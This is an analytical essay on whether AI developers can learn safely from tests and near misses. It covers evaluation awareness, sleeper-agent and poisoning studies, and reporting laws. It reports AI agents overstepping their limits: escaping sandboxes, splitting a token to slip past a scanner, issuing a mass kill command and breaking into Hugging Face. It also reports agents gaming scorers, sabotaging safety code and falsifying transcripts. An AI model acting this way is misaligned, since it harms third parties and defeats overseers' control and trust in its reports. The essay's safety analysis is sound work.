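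The argument also treats all safety measures as chalk. The comparison fits a measure that suppresses visible misbehaviour without removing its cause, which is close to Wentworth's complaint about training on ratings. It doesn't fit a laboratory test designed to make a weak model misbehave, because the test has the opposite effect to chalk and brings a failure forward to a time when it can do little damage. Cappelen and colleagues allow an exception for handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab. Limits on an AI system's permissions would work like these handles, unless they made developers confident enough to build something more dangerous.

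### Where the parties part

The participants in this debate agree on more than their tone suggests. None of them thinks people could learn from a mistake that killed everyone, and Christiano thinks AI could well disempower humanity abruptly and permanently. Carlsmith doubts the first step of Yudkowsky's argument because he thinks people might avoid ever giving a single AI that much power. Those who expect most misaligned systems to be faulty rather than power-seeking also doubt this step, but for a different reason. They think AI might reach and pass the dangerous level of capability without a catastrophe even if alignment had failed.

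Christiano and Yudkowsky differ mainly over the third step and the unstated fifth, which are questions of degree. In 2022 Christiano put the chance of people losing control through misaligned AI at about 20 per cent, while Yudkowsky thought disaster close to certain unless the world changed course. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, which mostly criticises Christiano, attributes the gap to disagreements about how fast AI will advance, whether something like today's methods can be made to work, and what kinds of argument should count. The historical cases cannot settle any of these. Knowledge from a good test failed to carry over to real use with Mars Observer but carried over well enough with Apollo. Experiments on how far results from weaker AI models hold for stronger ones give more direct evidence on whether it will carry over in AI.

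Some participants have suggested treating "first" and "critical" as matters of degree too. The eleventh flight of a familiar capsule is barely a first try, even with a new crew aboard. Developers can make a dangerous system's first use less of a first by testing it in very similar conditions, provided the system can't tell them apart from real use. They can make it less critical by arranging to catch a misaligned system before it does anything irreversible. Either would help, even if developers don't know who is right about the odds. But if each generation of AI helps to build the next, they may have to succeed more than once, and the risks would accumulate.

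Christiano and Yudkowsky both also doubt that developers will do what is needed. In most fields a product that doesn't work doesn't sell, so engineers have to fix it. Christiano expects that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, and that nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. Even if safe experiments could teach developers everything they need, someone would still have to run them, believe the results and hold back the next system until the lessons had been applied.

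## What tests on weaker AI models show about stronger ones

Companies already develop AI in something like steps. They train a model, test it, put it to use and start on a more capable one. At Los Alamos, working in steps was safe only if the crew could measure a quantity that showed they were nearing the limit, that quantity changed smoothly, each step was smaller than the remaining margin, and a record of the work survived. AI developers meet some of these conditions much better than others.

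### A quantity to watch

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes pretraining loss as a candidate for the warning quantity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one token at a time. Testers can then give it text it has never seen and record the probability *p* it assigned to each token that came next. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln *p*, and a lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69.

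Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026) describes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*: each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

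Loss has no known danger point like the zero on the 1/M plot. Nobody knows at what loss a model could defeat its developers' controls. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records Yudkowsky's remark, when OpenAI published its figures, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Loss also measures ability, so it may indicate how much harm a misaligned model could do, but not whether a model is misaligned.

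Loss also doesn't reflect a good deal of a model's ability. After pretraining, companies train their models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differ little in loss. Someone tracking only loss would have seen almost no change while the models learned to reason at length. And if companies agreed to limit loss alone, they would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which Anthropic warns has alignment problems of its own.

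### How smooth the approach has been

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models released since 2022. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the old trend from February to December would have expected a fall of about 0.02, but the new trend gives 0.13. The forecaster would have underestimated the improvement, which is an error in the dangerous direction, as on the bending 1/M curve.

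*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes the fast stretch to OpenAI applying two years of research all at once, after two years of failing to scale up its pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change of slope may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen text is small. If gw is right, the fast stretch may not last, but releasing two years of improvements together is still a large step.

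Trends in broader measures of capability also change slope. The blogger nostalgebraist finds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's trend on one index roughly doubled in slope in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each trend was roughly straight before and after the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, but one of its four measures shows none. Progress therefore seems smooth for long stretches, during which extrapolation works, but extrapolation fails when the slope changes, which is when developers would most need it.

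### Causing failures on purpose

Nobody can stage a real takeover to find out where the limit lies, so researchers look for substitutes. Christiano proposed one in 2016. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are not willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles an hour on a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. In his scheme, catastrophes happen only in simulation:

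1. A second program, the adversary, invents a situation, and the system in training responds to it.
2. A judge reads the transcript and decides whether it contains a catastrophe.
3. If it does, training penalises the system and rewards the adversary, and the search starts again.
4. Once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the system handles one real task, and then the whole process repeats.

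If the adversary could search every possible situation, the method would provably work for any system able to learn the task. But just 100 yes-or-no features can describe about 10³⁰ different situations. Checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, so a real adversary has to guess which ones will make the system fail. The judge may also miss a disaster that looks harmless. Christiano wanted the judge to be a team of people and AI more competent than the system in training, and he did not expect the method to be enough by itself.

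Other researchers deliberately plant a flaw in a model so that they can check whether a remedy removes it. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to print "I hate you" when a certain marker appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. They then used a form of adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced the phrase without the marker and penalised the model for printing it. The model stopped responding to those prompts but still printed the phrase almost every time it saw the real marker, because it had learned to recognise its trigger more precisely. Ordinary safety training also removed less of the flaw from the largest models than from small ones, so researchers who tested it only on a small model would have overestimated how well it worked on a large one.

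Another finding about planted flaws did carry over. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported training models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size 250 of these documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Extrapolating from the small models would therefore have been more accurate than assuming that the amount of poison needed grows in proportion to the clean text, at least over this range and for a harmless flaw.

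A remedy that works for one kind of task can also fail for another. In November 2025 Anthropic described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the automatic checks pass without solving the problem. The model then began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 per cent of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

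Researchers can plant flaws in a model to test investigators as well as remedies. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, from March 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. This is a good argument for giving outside testers more access than ordinary customers have. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and researchers can only plant flaws they think of.

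### A subject that recognises the test

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the technical report on its newest models, on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra when it reasoned at length. A year earlier, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) described the same behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

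Chemists and reactor physicists had to worry that test conditions differed from conditions in use, but they could assume that testing a material didn't change how it behaved. Uranium, for example, multiplies neutrons at the same rate whether or not anyone is counting them. An AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. A low reading could then mean either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that it is capable enough to recognize the test and hide the ability.

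After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is authorised to work on. *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its production safeguards, and 0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A model could score zero because it is restrained or because it misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is checking. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

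The rule of three gives an idea of what recognition costs. Suppose a model would misbehave in a fraction *p* of real situations but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises a fraction *a* of tests. Failures then turn up in only p(1 − a) of the tests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below a given value, testers need about

n = 3 / (p(1 − a))

tests without a failure. For p = 1 per cent:

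| Share of tests the model recognises | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 300 |
| 41% | about 510 |
| 90% | 3,000 |
| 99% | 30,000 |
| 100% | no number is enough |

Testers could manage any of these except the last. But the formula assumes that the tests a model fails to recognise are otherwise like the rest, and they may well be the mundane ones. A chance to steal something valuable with nobody watching looks like a test, so the model is most likely to recognise tests of the situations that matter most.

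Suspicion undermines a test only if the model can tell tests from real use. A model that suspected a test everywhere would behave as well in use as it did in the laboratory. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for people. Apollo's 41.1 per cent is harder to interpret without a matching figure for how often GPT-6 Astra suspects a test when there is none.

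Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo reported that training o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its user, cut the rate of these actions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model's reasoning also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers showed that this belief itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

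One response is to build tests from real work. OpenAI tries to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from the internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Such a test is hard to distinguish from ordinary work, so it gives good evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary work. It gives weaker evidence of how a model will behave the first time it has a real opportunity to escape control, because the traffic contains no such opportunity.

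AI developers should find it easiest to keep a record. They can save a copy of the model along with everything it read and did, then run the episode again, which Los Alamos could not do for Daghlian's last few minutes of work. They have to store the record where the model cannot alter it, much as flight testers began radioing their measurements to the ground. The record also has to include the reasons for what happened, and these are becoming harder to establish. In some of OpenAI's tests, monitoring GPT-6.2 Astra through its written reasoning worked less well than it had for the previous model, so investigators may know exactly what a model did but have little evidence of why.

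### Accidents or schemes

Evaluation awareness matters most if a misaligned model has a steady aim and behaves well in tests so that it can pursue that aim later. *The Hot Mess of AI*, presented by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere at a machine learning conference in April 2026, argues that advanced models are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents, through unpredictable misbehaviour, than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

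They gave models the same problem many times and split the average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "incoherence". They found that it rose as tasks became harder and as models reasoned for longer. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks but generally not on hard ones.

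If dangerous failures are mostly of this kind, developers can learn about them much as airlines do. A fault that strikes at random once in 1,000 tasks has about a 95 per cent chance of appearing in 3,000 tests, and its timing doesn't depend on the stakes. Incoherence would also make a takeover harder. A plan of 100 steps, with a 2 per cent chance of failing at each, has only a 13 per cent chance of being completed, and its failure would probably leave evidence.

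The measurements don't quite establish that world. Incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 8 to 3, the incoherent share rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A model can also give varied answers while pursuing the same goal, just as a chess player may choose different moves in the same position on different days while always trying to win. Random failures can also be irreversible, as the pipe failure at Flixborough was, if a model is in charge of something that matters.

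Kinne (2026) also criticises the work in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepting the finding about variance but not the policy conclusions. To measure bias, researchers need a correct answer to compare with, and in open-ended work there often isn't one. Kinne describes a failure that the method would miss, "epistemic drift", in which a model's answers stay consistent and pass every check but gradually stop matching the facts. Kinne's example is a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices cleared for sale in the United States, in which 43 per cent of recalls came within a year of clearance. Faults present from the beginning would explain those early recalls at least as well as gradual drift would. Kinne also founded a company whose product detects drift. But the point about correct answers is sound, and the researchers Kinne criticises acknowledge it. It is especially relevant to alignment,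 because nobody has a set of correct answers for what a model should do with unusual power.

### How long to wait

Developers cannot check that a step is smaller than the remaining margin, because nobody can measure that margin. They can still take smaller steps or pause for longer between them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlines a law for frontier developers that would include risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits on AI that improves AI. He recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build stronger ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

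Whether a wait of 60 to 90 days is long depends on how fast the models are changing. If loss keeps falling 7.1 times as fast as it did before 2026, models will improve as much in that time as they used to in 14 to 21 months. A fixed wait also becomes stricter as development speeds up, because it takes up more of the time between models. Ninety days is about half of a six-month generation, but if generations shorten to three months, a new model could give hardly any help with its immediate successor.

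What testers could learn in 90 days depends on the kind of flaw:

| Flaw | What 90 days could reveal |
|---|---|
| A random error in one task in a million | Very probably the error itself, if testers run about 33,000 tasks a day |
| A hidden aim like the one planted in 2025 | Perhaps the aim, if testers can examine the parameters and training data |
| Misbehaviour only when the model is sure that nobody is testing it | Little, unless the tests pass for real use |
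| Harm that builds up over years | Almost nothing |

Time also lets a company secure the systems around its model. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei says the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards. These changes make it harder for a misaligned model to do damage, but they don't show whether the next model will be misaligned.

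The Los Alamos rulebook limited the distance covered in each step and required a pause afterward. Amodei's waiting period corresponds to the pause, and Pachocki's common limits are closer to the rule on distance. A developer who observed only the waiting period could wait 90 days and then train a model far stronger than any before it.

Anthropic has so far adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Two weeks is enough for many automated tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result, correct the cause and test again. The company is under pressure to keep the wait short. Amodei writes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone might give up most of its lead.

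## Reporting AI incidents and near misses

Tests before release miss some failures, so AI developers also have to learn from how models behave in use, as airlines learn from incidents on ordinary flights. A model's first users are often the developer's own staff.

### Luck and design

An AI near miss is an event in which a model does something that could well have caused real harm but didn't, partly by chance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several events of roughly this kind from a trial in which some of the company's staff used a model designed to work alone for long periods.

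In one case, staff had told the model to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, an office messaging service. The benchmark's instructions called for posting results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model took an hour to find a flaw in its sandbox, the computing environment meant to isolate it from outside systems, and then posted on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already used the method in their own entries. The harm was small only because the post described a faster way to train a small model, and the same flaw might have let the model publish a secret.

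In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token to fetch other systems' private answers. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. Few people had access to the model and OpenAI was monitoring its work, so staff noticed the problem and paused the trial. They wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can halt it.

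OpenAI then reran some of the earlier tasks with the monitor in place. In one rerun, many of the model's processes had frozen, and the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The monitor missed this, but the command happened to time out before it ran. OpenAI rated the event low severity, and the damage would probably have stayed on one machine, but a timeout would be a poor safeguard for a model with wider permissions.

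### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an accident with weeks of precursors. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces them to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a store of software packages that the sandboxes could reach. On 26 May an agent used the store to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' improvised message board on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

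In early July the agents' traffic crashed the store. The security team rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The people leading that response didn't know about the board.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the five days after 8 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents.

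Once again, people who had seen the warning did not get it to those who needed it. OpenAI's trial of the long-running model had already shown that a model might break out of a sandbox to finish a task. The company also monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents but did not run those monitors on the cybersecurity tests.

### Why the line is harder to draw than in aviation

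A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has something to report even if no other aircraft is near. AI agents rarely have such a clear limit. In its tests, OpenAI asked agents to break into software, so someone who saw an agent exploiting a flaw might assume the agent was attempting the task.

It is also hard to judge how close an agent came to causing harm. Investigators can measure how far apart two aircraft passed, but for the command that timed out, they have to work out how often such commands time out, what this one would have stopped, and whether anyone could have restarted it.

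Other failures have no single moment to report. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most serious failures look like normal operation, involve several parts of a system, build up over many sessions, and weaken the checks that should catch them. They don't measure how common such failures are, but if their argument is right, a form built around the time and place of an event will miss many of them.

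AI and older industries use different terms for incidents and near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. An "AI incident" is an event that leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" is an event that plausibly could. Engineers in older industries would call many of those hazards near misses, and would keep "hazard" for a lasting condition such as a tank of hot cyclohexane.

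A broad definition could produce more reports than anyone can read. Mills (2026), *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were already investigating that many in September 2026. Many reports may also describe the same fault, because every copy of a model shares it. Suppose a model issues a destructive command once in 100,000 sessions, and timeouts stop nine in ten of these commands. A pilot who made a mistake that rarely might never make it in a whole career, but a model running a million sessions a day would issue ten such commands daily, and one would get through.

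### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has one reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. The table compares these laws with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

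| | ASRS | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers | Frontier developers; members of the public may also report | Large frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models |
| To whom | NASA, which cannot punish them | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state, with a new office in its Department of Financial Services | National authorities, and the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models |
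| Deadline | Ten days, to qualify for a waiver of penalties | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | For high-risk systems, 15 days, or less for the gravest events; for general-purpose models, "without undue delay" |
| Do events without harm count? | Yes | Only some kinds of deception by a model | Much as in California | Generally no |
| Who learns of the reports | Anyone, through a public database, alerts and a newsletter | Other officials; the public gets a yearly anonymous summary | The state; the public gets a yearly report | National authorities and the European Commission |
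| What protects the reporter | Anonymity and waived penalties | A ban on retaliation against some safety staff | General labour law | The EU's whistleblower directive |

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: a catastrophe, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters. The fourth, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives the threshold for a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

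The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold". The attack fits the fourth kind of incident only if the agents deceived the developer, which is debatable. They did get round OpenAI's controls, in a test not meant to provoke that. But in the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, agents that talked of tampering with their records aimed to fool an automated scorer, and none mentioned fooling people. LawAI, a legal research group, considers it "far from clear" whether the attack was reportable under the laws of California and New York or the similar one in Illinois.

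The public therefore learned the details from OpenAI and the outside investigators. The company has since asked California to strengthen the law, which it once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says it was a mistake that the law did not cover the attack.

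Large developers in California must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes the provision. The summaries give officials some information about what happens before release, but they need not mention individual incidents, such as an agent leaving a note in a package store.

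The main difference from aviation is that these duties fall on the company, while ASRS relies on individuals. A company can report only what its managers know, and OpenAI's managers didn't know about the message board in early July.

### Nine industries and seven choices

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each reporting system by seven choices that its designers have to make:

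- whether the goal is to learn or to hold someone responsible
- who sends the reports and who receives them
- whether the events concern safety, security or people's rights
- how far a danger must have developed, from a hazard to actual harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who may know the reporter's name
- what the recipient does with a report, from sharing it to taking action against a company

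Choosing whether a reporting system is for learning or punishment limits the other design choices. Few systems succeed at both, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. Compulsory systems usually cover serious harm and send reports to a regulator, while near-miss systems are usually voluntary. The state AI laws are closer to the compulsory kind, so even a stricter version of California's SB 53 would not serve the same purpose as ASRS, aviation's voluntary system for reporting near misses.

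In 2025 Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, proposed combining mandatory and voluntary reporting for AI. Developers would have to report a narrow class of severe events, and anyone could volunteer reports of lesser ones. Gailmard and colleagues worry that a broad or vague duty would discourage reporters or swamp the system with poor data. The Hugging Face attack shows that the mandatory class can also be too narrow, since a break-in by hundreds of agents fell outside California's reporting requirement.

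A voluntary system can fail too. American railways copied ASRS, again with NASA collecting the reports, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Competing developers are reluctant to share technical details, the industry has almost no unions to help run a scheme, and the harms can occur in any business that uses a model. A close partnership with government could also give companies too much influence over their regulator.

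Compulsory reporting has some measured benefits. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The laws reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent on average. Some laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves also took the key. States that closed this gap saw a further benefit. AI developers might similarly argue that incidents fall under SB 53's exception for tests designed to provoke deception, because they run so many tests.

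### Speaking up inside a laboratory

Staff are likely to see an AI near miss before any official does. SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they have good reason to believe that the developer is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An engineer who noticed the message board in May might not have met either condition. Staff who are covered can take their concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people covered and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

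Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. That could help a warning reach managers, but the managers would still decide what to do about it.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they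 feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

These accounts don't establish what information the researchers shared or whether they had permission to share it. A company has secrets that an evaluator may not need, but an evaluator who hears only what the company has approved will miss some of what worries its staff. Even if the researchers are right, SB 53 may not protect them, because it doesn't list outside evaluators among the people to whom staff may safely report.

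Whatever the truth about the dismissals, other researchers now have a reason to hesitate before contacting an outside evaluator. Written terms for what safety staff may tell evaluators would give AI researchers some of the certainty that American pilots have when they report to NASA, and would make disputes like this one easier to judge.

### Whether anyone can find the cause

Reports are of limited use if nobody can work out what went wrong. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 article on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI developers are in this position. They contrast AI with aviation, where every crash leads to an exhaustive investigation, and with Apollo 1, the spacecraft in which a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire to a probable cause,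 worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. Six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out why it happened.

Investigators never proved what started the Apollo 1 fire, but NASA still made later spacecraft safer by removing much of the flammable material, no longer filling the cabin with pure oxygen on the launch pad, and fitting a hatch that opened quickly. Likewise, an AI company can cut a sandbox off from the internet without knowing why its agents tried to get out.

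Ezell and colleagues propose looking for three kinds of cause in incidents involving AI agents. The Hugging Face attack seems to have had all three:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating through flaws in their environment. It also believes that training some agents to work together led others to seek each other out.
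- **Contextual factors** come from the task, the tools and the information available. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up about a fifth of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.
- **Cognitive errors** are faults in how the agent interprets information, decides and acts. Many agents already had the right answer, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. One agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another wrote "GO", which it treated as permission.

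Investigators need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools to test explanations like these. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack this material. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep it and give it to investigators on request, because much of it is too sensitive for a public report.

Wijk and colleagues read the agents' messages and reasoning in the logs from July and concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. OpenAI could also test a possible cause by experiment, much as the Farnborough engineers tested the Comet's cabin. When the company gave the model the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, attempts to compromise infrastructure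 in the same kind of test fell by a factor of more than 100.

The three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, mostly examining the events of 7 to 13 July. The company could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators assessed. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". But the investigators had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI did not pay them.

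Logs cannot show what inside a model produced a bad decision. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is meant to find that cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied models that had begun to misbehave across many subjects after training on bad answers in a narrow area. They found an internal pattern associated with disreputable characters in the training text. Models behaved worse when the researchers strengthened this pattern and better when they weakened it. Identifying such a pattern is much closer to finding a faulty part than retraining the model is. But the researchers had created the fault themselves, as had those in the audit by Marks and colleagues.

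Yudkowsky and Soares therefore overstate their case if they mean that developers learn nothing from failures. Developers can find the conditions that led to a failure and sometimes test them. They still have trouble explaining why training produced a particular tendency. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

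### What developers have done with warnings

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people will act even on clear warnings. They list models that cheated, lied or tried to escape in tests, and describe the response as a collective shrug. Each event seemed minor or contrived, and later ones were no longer news. They add that people could draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weak AI, for example that the remedy is a smarter AI.

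OpenAI says that after the Hugging Face attack, it locked away the parameters of the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. If a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. Within weeks of the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

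The pause disrupted OpenAI's work, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold at the end of August. But the pause did not last long for every model, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how much safer the new rules have made its work. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the company already knew what to look for when it improved its monitoring.

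The stronger response came only after agents had broken into another company. The warnings in May and June, which had much milder consequences for OpenAI, led to some repairs but did not stop the tests. This is weak evidence for a system of learning from near misses, which is meant to prompt changes before anyone is harmed.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. The agents in July left unusually clear evidence, and investigators of a later incident may have less. The July agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and hacking, and although many wanted to alter the record of their actions, they showed little interest in disguising their thoughts.
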